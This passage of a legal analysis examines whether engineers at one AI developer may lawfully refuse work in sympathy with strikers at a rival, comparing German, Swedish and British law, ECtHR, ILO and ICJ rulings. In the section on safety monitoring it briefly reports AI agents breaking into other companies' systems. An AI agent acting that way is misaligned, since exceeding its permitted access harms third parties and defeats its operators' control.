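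No court in Germany, Sweden or Britain has decided such a case, so one can only reason from rulings about printers, bus drivers and airport staff.

### A refusal that may help A

Under the BAG's 2007 test, a sympathy strike must not be obviously unsuited to supporting the main dispute. The printers easily met this requirement because they could help stop the publisher's newspaper from appearing. But by refusing to work, B's engineers would delay a product that may compete with A's, which would give A time to catch up or pull ahead.

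The refusal may even weaken the strike at A. A strike hurts an AI developer partly because its competitors keep working, so A loses ground to B every week that its staff are out. In a 1980 case on lockouts, the BAG recognised that narrowly limited strikes sharpen the conflicts of interest between competing employers. If B slows down too, A loses less ground, and the engineers have reduced the pressure that A's strikers are giving up pay to exert.

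Rieble would probably find the refusal unsuitable. He thinks a strike against an outside employer can work only if it disrupts the supplies or sales of the employer in the main dispute, or if both companies belong to the same group. Neither is true of A and B. He writes that the BAG's view that employers can influence each other informally is nonsense, since no employer will give in to a union just because an outsider asks. A request from a direct competitor would presumably carry even less weight.

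The union has several replies but needs only one that is not plainly untenable, because the court must respect the union's judgement on tactics. The simplest is that the refusal encourages A's strikers to hold out, which the BAG finds especially likely when everyone involved belongs to the same union.

A and B compete for researchers as well as customers. If forty engineers at B publicly give up pay over how A treats its staff, people whom A wants to hire will hear about it. AI executives seem to care what researchers think, since OpenAI's president dropped a planned political donation after some researchers criticised the recipient. But cancelling a donation is much easier than withdrawing a public accusation of misconduct.

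The union could add that B is profiting from the strike at A, and that the refusal reduces that profit and gives B's managers a reason to want the dispute settled. A's advantage from the refusal may also be small. A ten-day refusal at B will not give A a lead over other developers that carry on working, and the union could choose a product that A does not compete with.

Greiner (2018) supports a lenient approach in *Das arbeitskampfrechtliche Verhältnismäßigkeitsprinzip*, a study published by a union-linked research institute. He sees the test as a check for excess and finds the BAG's examples of obviously unsuitable or unnecessary sympathy strikes rather contrived. He also cites two critics of the ruling who can hardly imagine a real case in which the employers are too far apart for the strike to have any effect.

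However, A and B are close competitors, and the BAG did not discuss an employer that gains from a strike at another company. A judge could reasonably find a strike that helps the opponent less suitable than one that merely has no effect on it.

The refusal would probably pass the proportionality test. B would have to show that A obviously gains more from the delay than it loses in reputation and recruitment, and nobody can measure that reliably. The union would have serious difficulty defending the refusal only if B were about to launch a direct rival to A's main product, because A's benefit would then be concrete while the harm to its reputation would still be speculative.

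### Whether something milder would do

A letter or a demonstration would be milder than a refusal of work, but German courts let the union decide whether milder steps are enough. They did so again in March 2026, after the union ver.di had called warning strikes between 18 and 22 March in a dispute over pay and hours at a Bavarian public transport company. The company asked for an urgent order to stop the strikes. The labour court refused in ArbG Nürnberg's *Einstweilige Verfügung, Arbeitskampf, Streikrecht, Verhältnismäßigkeit, Notdienstvereinbarung, Widerruf Streikaufruf, Unterlassungsanspruch* (2026), and the regional court rejected the appeal the next day in LArbG Nürnberg's *Einstweilige Verfügung auf Streikuntersagung bzw. Widerruf eines Streikaufrufes im Bereich der Daseinsvorsorge* (2026).

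The company argued that the two sides had talked too briefly to justify strikes of this length. They had met on three days, for three to six hours each time. The regional court applied the 2007 test and found no link between how long the parties talk and how long a strike may last. It also found that the strike was not obviously unnecessary, because the company had called the demands too high and so was not ready simply to accept them.

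The answer could be different in a dispute like OpenAI's, where an internal memo endorsed the dismissed researchers' recommendations. If A offered to sign an agreement on the terms its staff wanted, a refusal at B would be obviously unnecessary. A sympathetic memo without such an offer would probably not be enough, because A's staff could not enforce it.

If B's engineers belonged to a different union from A's staff, the union at A would also have to want their help. Rieble thinks that union should ask for help by formal resolution. The BAG did not require a resolution, but one would be useful evidence.

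### The harm to B

The union gets no latitude on whether the refusal harms B too much. Compared with the printers' strike, the figures are:

| | Printing company, 2004 | B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees taking part | About 20 of 190 | 40 of 400 |
| Length | One night shift | Ten working days |
| Working days or shifts affected | About 20 | 400 |
| Loss | €2,500 | Unknown |

About a tenth of the workforce takes part in each case, but B's engineers take part for ten times as long. The printing company lost about €125 for each missed shift. At that rate B would lose €50,000. This estimate is probably far too low for a delayed AI product, although B can reduce its loss by accepting the engineers' offer of other work.

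Headcount can also understate a refusal's effect. ArbG Frankfurt a. M. (2013), a ruling on claims for damages over industrial action at Frankfurt airport in February 2012, records that the airport company had about 18,000 employees, of whom only 86 directed aircraft on the apron. An airport cannot run for long without them. If B's forty include everyone who understands a crucial part of the agent, B could fairly say that the refusal has stopped the whole project.

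The union's best argument is that the main weight of the dispute remains at A. A hundred people striking there for fifteen working days amounts to 1,500 working days, compared with 400 at B. The companies are in the same industry, the same union runs both actions, and the engineers have set an end date. The BAG has also been reluctant to stop strikes. Rieble complained in 2008 that it had never found one disproportionate.

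B can answer that its only connection with A is as a competitor. The printing company had close ties to the publisher, and the judges still mentioned the shortness of the strike as a further reason for allowing it. Greiner's defence of sympathy strikes does not help the engineers much either, because A and B were never one business. He argues that companies weaken unions by moving the departments where a strike would hurt most into separate subsidiaries, and that sympathy strikes can restore the balance.

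The rivalry counts against the engineers here too, because a court that is unsure whether the refusal puts any pressure on A will be less willing to make B bear a large loss for it. A ten-day refusal therefore looks slightly too long when the employer has no ties to A, though a judge could reasonably disagree. A refusal of a day or two would probably be lawful.

### Whether B could stop it in time

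Even if B is right about the ten days, it might not get an order while the refusal lasts. The Nuremberg courts explained that an order against a strike usually decides the matter for good, because the union cannot hold the same strike later. They therefore apply a strict standard and weigh the consequences for both sides. The employer has to make it credible that the strike is unlawful, and some regional courts require it to be *obviously* unlawful. Neither Nuremberg court decided which standard is correct, since both saw nothing unlawful about the strike.

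The arguments in B's case are so finely balanced that the refusal is not obviously unlawful. If the judge took the stricter view, the refusal would probably go ahead, and B would have to sue for damages afterwards and show that the union's officials were at fault, which is difficult when the law is so unclear.

Rieble points out that urgent cases of this kind end at the regional labour courts and never reach the BAG. In practice, a regional judge would therefore make the final decision on whether the ten days could continue, and these judges do not all decide alike. Arens (2012), in *German labour court bans Frankfurt airport strike*, reported that in 2012 a Frankfurt court banned a planned solidarity strike by air traffic controllers at the airport and, hours later, the strike by ground crew.

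### If A and B have closer ties

*B supplies A with computing power or a component.* This would largely solve the rivalry problem, provided the engineers refuse the work A depends on. If they kept serving A and refused only to build an unrelated agent, they would put no more pressure on A than before. Unions have long used this method, as Swedish unions did against Tesla. According to Heuking's *No claim to damages for parties harmed by an unlawful strike?* (2015), the German metalworkers' union IG Metall struck at key suppliers with few employees to disrupt the whole car industry and conserve its strike fund.

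Ten days would then probably be lawful if the supply relationship is substantial. The printing company depended on the newspaper for most of its turnover. If A buys 1% of B's computing power and could easily replace it, the relationship would carry little weight. Rieble objects even to strikes at important suppliers, because an effective strike can still be unfair to the supplier. If effectiveness were enough, he says, one could also allow employers to lock out union members' spouses. But the BAG has accepted that close supply ties can justify drawing an outside employer into a dispute.

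*A and B have the same controlling owner.* The owner loses money if B's product is late and can tell A's managers to settle. Any lead that A gains over B is worth little to an owner of both. The BAG explained why a group can count as one economic unit by pointing to the German rule that a group must present its accounts as if it were a single company. A ten-day refusal would probably be lawful in this case too.

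A shared investor would not be enough, because the BAG's reasoning depends on a parent that controls both companies. A fund with a tenth of the shares in each could ask A to settle but could not force it to. Rieble thinks even control does not justify the strike. He asks why a subsidiary should bear the cost of another company's dispute without a claim to compensation from the parent.

Suppose B agrees, after the strike has begun, to run the safety tests that A's three dismissed researchers used to run. A can then hold out longer, and the union can argue that B has given up its neutrality, although the BAG did not say how much interference that takes. B would have a good answer if it had signed the contract a year earlier, or had instead hired other people to do similar tests on its own models.

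The engineers would be in the strongest position if they refused only the tests for A. This would hurt A directly and cost B no more than the income from one contract. If they refused to work on the agent product instead, B's conduct would still help their case, but the court would wonder why they had not refused the tests for A.

### If the refusal lasts three months

Forty engineers would withhold 2,600 days' work on the product over 65 working days. If the strike at A still lasted three weeks, the refusal would be unlawful for most of that time, because sympathy action normally may not outlast the main strike. Most of the conflict would also have moved to B, and the BAG does not accept such a shift.

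If A's hundred strikers stayed out for the same three months, they would account for 6,500 working days, and the dispute would still be centred on A. But B would have lost a tenth of its engineers on an important product for those three months, over a dispute it could not settle. If the companies had no ties, the refusal would probably be disproportionate. If they had a common owner or an important supply contract, the result would be hard to predict, because the 2007 ruling concerned a stoppage of a single shift.

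The union might quote ArbG Nürnberg, which held that unions have latitude over how long a strike lasts and saw no sign that three days exceeded that latitude. However, the transport company belonged to the employers' association from which the union wanted an agreement, so it could press the association from within to make a better offer, whereas B has no such influence over A.

### Safety monitoring and security repairs

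Some of B's engineers may do work that protects the public. They might maintain the monitoring that stops B's agents from breaking into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or repair security holes that attackers are already using. If they simply stopped this work, it could harm people who have nothing to do with either company.

German law deals with this through emergency cover, the minimum work that continues during a strike. ArbG Nürnberg cited federal rulings of 1982 and 1995 for the view that a strike without any cover may be unlawful. Cover should prevent the strike from destroying the employer's equipment or endangering other people. Unions and employers usually agree on the details, and the transport company and ver.di had done so in January.

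Emergency cover does not have to keep the business running. The company complained that its agreement covered securing equipment and averting danger but did not guarantee a transport service. Both courts still allowed the strike. LArbG Nürnberg held that there is no general ban on strikes even in essential services, and that a court must look at which service is affected and how badly. Strikes may not endanger life, health or other basic needs, which is why hospitals must continue to treat emergencies. Passengers who could not get to work or school were seriously inconvenienced, but they had several days' warning and a reduced timetable.

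The regional court contrasted this with a Saxon case of June 2024. A union had called a series of short strikes, sometimes with only a few hours' notice, that disrupted the journeys of about 1,800 schoolchildren a day. It had also refused to help organise emergency cover. The Saxon court ordered the union to take part in an emergency service but did not ban the whole strike.

A court would probably treat B's engineers similarly. They could refuse to add features to the agent, but would have to leave enough people to keep the monitoring running and deal with serious attacks. If they refused to provide any cover and someone was in real danger, a judge would probably order them to provide it, and might stop the refusal altogether if they still refused. The same would apply in a dispute with their own employer, since the danger to the public is the same.

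Unlike a hospital, an AI agent can often be switched off. If forty engineers stop monitoring it and B keeps it running to protect revenue, B is responsible for much of the danger. The union could argue that emergency cover need only include a safe shutdown. That argument would work for an agent that books restaurant tables, but not for one that a hospital or power company relies on, because a sudden shutdown might itself hurt people.

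If B's other 360 engineers can do the monitoring, the public is safe without the forty. But if only three people understand the system, those three should probably stay at work. A sensible agreement would name the people on call, list the kinds of incident they must handle, and specify who decides in a doubtful case.

The union should not choose to withdraw monitoring in order to frighten the public. LArbG Nürnberg accepted that a transport strike may affect passengers more than the company, but noted that ver.di had not deliberately aimed the strike at outsiders. Engineers supporting dismissed safety researchers would also find it awkward to explain why they had made a product less safe.

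### The same facts in Sweden and Britain

This table covers cases where a union has called the refusal and given proper notice, the main dispute is lawful, and any agreement at B contains only the ordinary peace obligation.

| Facts | Likely result in Germany | Likely result in Sweden | Likely result in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are competitors without ties; ten days | Doubtful; a day or two probably lawful | Lawful | No immunity |
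| B supplies A, and the engineers refuse that work | Probably lawful | Lawful | No immunity |
| The same owner controls A and B | Probably lawful | Lawful | No immunity |
| B took over A's work during the strike | More likely lawful, especially if the engineers refuse that work | Lawful | No immunity |
| Three months | Probably unlawful without close ties | Lawful while the action at A continues | No immunity; B can claim more |
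| Safety monitoring or security repairs | Unlawful if it endangers people and there is no emergency cover | Probably lawful, but the state might step in | No immunity; possibly a crime |

In Sweden, neither the rivalry between the companies nor the length of the refusal matters, as long as the refusal supports lawful action at A. The Co-Determination Act has no general rule on emergency cover, but Swedish unions usually exempt work that protects life. The basic agreement of 1938 also includes a procedure for conflicts that threaten vital public services, though the agreement may not bind a union of engineers. In an extreme case, parliament could pass a law to end the conflict.

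In Britain, B would not be a party to the dispute even if it had the same owner as A. In *Dimbleby v NUJ* (1984), the House of Lords treated two companies with the same parent and shareholders as separate employers, so a dispute with one was not a dispute with the other. Supplying A or taking over its work would not make B a party either.

In Britain, danger to the public can only make the engineers' position worse. Under section 240 of the 1992 Act, it is a crime to break an employment contract "wilfully and maliciously" with reason to believe that doing so will probably endanger life, cause serious injury or expose valuable property to serious damage. Prosecutors hardly ever use the section, and it would not cover a refusal to write new features. An engineer who knowingly left a dangerous agent unmonitored would be at greater risk of prosecution.

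## Whether international law requires protection for sympathy action

Lord Hendy told the Lords in July 2025 that the British ban on secondary action breaches two treaties Britain has ratified. One is Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1948 treaty on freedom of association. The other is the European Social Charter of 1961, whose Article 6(4) recognises a right to collective action, including strikes, "in cases of conflicts of interest". Lord Leong answered that Britain complies with both treaties and with Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

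Hendy's concession on the European Convention matters because, of the three treaties, only the Convention has a court whose judgments bind Britain. That court has ruled on the ban once, against a union Hendy advised.

### Seventeen railway workers

In August 2007 a company in the Jarvis railway group transferred twenty maintenance workers to an unrelated company, Hydrex. The workers kept their old terms until March 2009, when Hydrex said it would reduce those terms to the level of its other staff. Their union, the RMT, said this would cut their pay by 36 to 40%.

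By the time the union held a strike ballot, only seventeen of the workers were left. They struck from 6 to 9 November 2009. Hydrex improved its offer and the union recommended it, but all nine members who voted turned it down. They eventually had to accept the new terms. The union also had 569 members at Jarvis. It believed that a strike there, or even the threat of one, would have made Hydrex back down, but section 224 of the 1992 Act prevented this.

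The union lost its case at the European Court of Human Rights, *National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers v. the United Kingdom* (2014). But the court accepted that Article 11 covers sympathy action, so Britain had to justify its ban. The article gives people the right to join unions "for the protection of" their interests, and the British government argued that the Jarvis workers had no interest of their own in the dispute. The court disagreed. The ILO and Charter bodies regard sympathy action as part of trade union freedom, and many European states have long allowed it, so the court saw no reason to read Article 11 much more narrowly.

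All seven judges thought the UK had justified the ban. They accepted that it was meant to protect people outside a dispute as well as employers. A state has little discretion when it restricts the core of union activity, for example by dissolving a union, and more when it restricts a secondary activity, which is how the judges classed sympathy action. The RMT had still been able to bargain with Hydrex and call a strike there, and the right to strike does not guarantee that a strike will succeed.

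The ban also concerned economic policy, where the court normally accepts a parliament's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The judges took it as a sign of democratic consensus that the ban had lasted more than twenty years and through two changes of government.

They recognised that Britain was among the strictest countries in Europe on sympathy action, but this did not by itself put it in breach. A 2007 survey cited by both sides named only three other EU states that did not permit such action: Austria, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. France, which Leong included in his list of similar countries, was not one of them.

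In 2025, Leong quoted the passage about democratic consensus. It supports his argument on the European Convention, but not on the other two treaties. The judges wrote that they had no power to decide whether Britain complied with ILO or Charter standards, and that their ruling should not cast doubt on what the expert bodies had found.

### Reviewing a ban and reviewing a strike

The RMT argued that a total ban cannot be proportionate because it treats every case alike. The government replied that Parliament had chosen a clear rule. The judges accepted this because deciding case by case can lead to uncertainty and endless litigation. They noted that Britain had managed with a milder restriction between 1980 and 1990, and that the government did not claim it had been unworkable, but they did not require Parliament to choose the mildest rule that would work. They asked whether the ban was within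 the range of choices open to Parliament and struck a fair balance overall.

A German labour court, which has no such statute to defer to, would have considered how long the Jarvis workers meant to strike and how the two companies were connected. The same union represented both groups of workers, who were former colleagues doing the same work at the same sites. But Jarvis and Hydrex had no common owner, and hundreds of people at Jarvis would have been striking for seventeen at Hydrex, which would have shifted most of the conflict to Jarvis, a company outside the original dispute. A one-day strike at Jarvis might well have been lawful in Germany, but a long one probably would not have been.

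As a fallback, the RMT suggested that Britain could allow sympathy action where there was some link between the two groups of workers, similar to the closeness that German judges look for. The government called the idea too vague, and the court did not require Britain to adopt it.

The European Convention does not oblige Sweden to restrict sympathy action either. In *Gustafsson v Sweden* (1996), unions boycotted a restaurant and cut off its deliveries after the owner refused to sign a collective agreement. The court accepted that this caused him considerable economic damage but held that Sweden did not have to protect him. British and Swedish law can therefore both comply with the Convention.

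### What the ILO and Charter committees have found

The 20 independent specialists on the ILO's Committee of Experts review how states apply the conventions they have ratified. The committee first criticised the British restrictions in 1989. In 1995 it called the loss of immunity a serious impediment to workers' right to take sympathy action, and in 2012 it again asked the government to review section 224. Its general view is that workers should be able to strike in sympathy if the strike they support is lawful. This is close to the Swedish rule, and the committee does not add a proportionality test.

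A second ILO body, the Committee on Freedom of Association, takes the same view of sympathy strikes. It hears complaints and includes members from governments, employers and unions. According to Hendy, the ILO last commented on the ban when it suggested talks after the P&O dismissals. In Parallel Parliament's *Industrial Relations* (2023), a minister was asked about the committee's recommendations, probably the ones Hendy refers to, and promised only that the government would consider them.

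Judge Wojtyczek agreed with the result in the RMT case but thought Article 11 did not cover sympathy action at all. The ILO experts usually write that a general ban "could lead to abuse", and in his view this wording identifies a risk but does not clearly establish a breach. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1995 comment or with the committee's repeated requests that Britain change its law.

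In 2010 the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors the European Social Charter, found Britain in breach because workers could lawfully act only against their own employer, even if another company really controlled their conditions. The Committee considered that this left workers too little scope to defend their interests.

In its latest review, *Conclusions XXIII-1* (2026), the European Committee of Social Rights again found Britain in breach of Article 6(4), but for different reasons. The grounds listed by the Campaign for Trade Union Freedom concern the police, prison officers and the armed forces. In this round the committee assessed only answers to set questions, and the questions on strikes covered court orders and prohibitions and restrictions in particular sectors. The ban on secondary action appears only in the part on collective bargaining, in a summary of comments by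 the Institute of Employment Rights, a pro-union think tank. The committee therefore neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier criticism of the ban.

### The government's reply

Leong answered that all three treaties allow restrictions "necessary in a democratic society". The phrase comes from the European Convention, and the Charter has a similar clause. But the Charter committee knew about that clause when it found Britain in breach. It is also wary of blanket rules. In January it called the ban on strikes by prison officers disproportionate because the ban does not distinguish between their different functions. The committee is therefore unlikely to accept a rule that treats an hour-long sympathy stoppage the same as a month-long one.

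Convention 87 has no such clause. It requires unions to respect the law of the land and lets states decide how far it applies to the armed forces and police. The government can still argue that a right the convention does not mention must have some limits, and that nobody has settled what they are.

In the RMT case, the government also replied that the committees were worried about employers who hide behind complicated company structures, and that this had nothing to do with Hydrex. The judges largely agreed. The point would also count against B's engineers, because A and B are separate businesses. But it does not fully answer the ILO experts, whose general view on sympathy strikes is not limited to related companies.

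Hendy has the stronger argument on the two disputed treaties if one accepts the committees as the proper interpreters. The government can reject the committees' findings without disobeying a court.

### What force the findings have

The ILO experts describe their own opinions as not binding. The Charter committee assesses compliance from a legal standpoint, but the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a political body, decides whether to send a state a recommendation. As of 2014 it had sent Britain none about secondary action, although a committee of government representatives had urged Britain to comply.

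The RMT withdrew a parallel complaint to the ILO. It explained that it had given priority to its case at the European Court of Human Rights because Britain had ignored the ILO's criticism but would have to carry out a judgment by the court.

British courts apply a treaty only if Parliament has made it part of domestic law. Parliament did this for most of the rights in the European Convention, which is why the Supreme Court could make its declaration in *Mercer* and why ministers then changed the law. It has not done so for Convention 87 or the Charter. Judges may use such treaties to interpret a statute that has two possible meanings, but section 224 is clear, so B would get its injunction even if the judge was sure that the ILO experts were right.

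### The International Court of Justice

Since 1989, employers' representatives at the ILO have argued that Convention 87 does not protect strikes at all. Because of this dispute, the ILO committee that discusses individual breaches examined none in 2012. In November 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice to decide whether the convention protects the right to strike. Britain submitted a written statement in May 2024 and withdrew it that October, after Labour had come to power, but British government lawyers still spoke at the hearings a year later.

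On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike (*Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026).

Convention 87 does not mention strikes, but it gives unions the right to organise their "activities" to defend workers' interests, and the judges considered a strike such an activity. They found support in two United Nations human rights treaties of 1966 that almost all parties to Convention 87 have also joined. One of these treaties expressly protects the right to strike. The records of the 1948 negotiations were inconclusive because the drafters had mostly discussed whether public officials could strike.

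The opinion does not decide whether states must allow sympathy action. The judges expressly left open the content and scope of the right to strike and the conditions for using it. Their working definition of a strike includes stopping work to express or support grievances. A sympathy strike would fit that definition, but a general definition is weak support for a duty on which the judges did not rule.

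Hendy can still draw some help from the International Court of Justice's opinion. In 2014 the government could tell the Strasbourg court that the very existence of a right to strike was controversial within the ILO, but that argument is now much weaker. The International Court of Justice also said that it may give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, which have criticised the British ban for decades. However, it gave them this weight on a point that most states already accepted, whereas states differ a good deal over sympathy action. An early draft of the request for the opinion had also asked whether the Committee of Experts may define the limits of the right to strike, but the final version omitted that question and the judges declined to reintroduce it.

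The advisory opinion does not bind British courts but carries authority as an interpretation of the convention, according to Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on the right to strike*. Lewis Silkin's *What does an international 'right to strike' mean for UK employers?* (2026) says the opinion may affect how those courts approach future cases on industrial action. That seems possible where a statute is ambiguous. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (July 2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion.

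### Viking and Laval

EU law can limit industrial action that crosses borders. In *Viking* (2007), a Finnish ferry company wanted to re-register a ship in Estonia and employ a cheaper crew. A Finnish union threatened to strike, and an international union federation told its members in other countries not to negotiate with the company. In *Laval*, decided a week later, Swedish builders blockaded a school site where a Latvian company was using its own workers, and electricians joined in sympathy. The EU's Court of Justice recognised the right to strike as fundamental. But it held that industrial action that hinders a company from setting up or providing services in another member state must have a legitimate aim such as protecting workers, be suited to that aim, and go no further than necessary. In *Viking* it told the national court to check whether jobs or conditions were under serious threat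 and whether the union had milder means available. It found the *Laval* blockade unjustified, and the Swedish Labour Court later ordered the unions to pay damages.

This test is stricter on unions than the BAG's, because the existence of a milder alternative can make the action unlawful even if the union's choice was not obviously wrong. It would rarely apply to B's engineers, whose refusal does not stop anyone from doing business across a border. It could apply to the main dispute if A were a German company opening an office in Stockholm and a Swedish union tried to stop it with a blockade. If the blockade was unlawful, B's engineers could not lawfully support it. Britain has left the EU, so the rulings no longer restrict engineers in London.

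### What could change for B's engineers

A new case in Strasbourg would need stronger facts than the RMT had. The judges noted that the ban might sometimes prevent any industrial action at all, because the workers directly concerned could not strike themselves, and that this would undermine the substance of trade union freedom. Three of them added that they would have had no doubt about the outcome if the essence of the right had been affected. The P&O seafarers were in a situation close to the one the judges described.

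The three researchers also have no work left to withhold, but their former colleagues at A could lawfully strike for them in Britain. The government would say this is enough. A union could reply that A's staff are too frightened to strike, but this would be hard to prove. Even if the union won, the ruling would come too late for a ten-day refusal. The RMT waited more than four years after the Hydrex strike for its judgment. Parliament might then respond by creating a narrow exception for people in the seafarers' position.

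The engineers would gain more if Parliament adopted the ILO experts' rule. A British union could then call them out on strike in support of any lawful strike at A, including one for reinstatement. The researchers' grievance would probably not be enough without a strike. No committee can make Parliament adopt the rule. Britain's next report on the Charter is due on 31 December 2026, but the government does not have to propose a change in the law.

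Engineers in Sweden and Germany already have some right to take sympathy action, so the treaties matter there mainly if someone tries to remove that right. The RMT ruling suggests that Sweden could abolish it without breaching the European Convention, at least if unions could still strike against their members' own employers. The ILO and European Social Charter committees would almost certainly object.

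A pending complaint may show whether the Charter also restricts milder reforms. A Finnish teachers' union argues that Finland's recent limits on sympathy strikes are neither necessary nor proportionate. The Charter committee declared the complaint admissible on 19 May 2026, according to comments on the case by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026). The committee appears not to have ruled on the merits by early December. If the Finnish union wins, Swedish unions will have a new argument against the proportionality rule that employers want, though the Swedish parliament could still pass such a rule.
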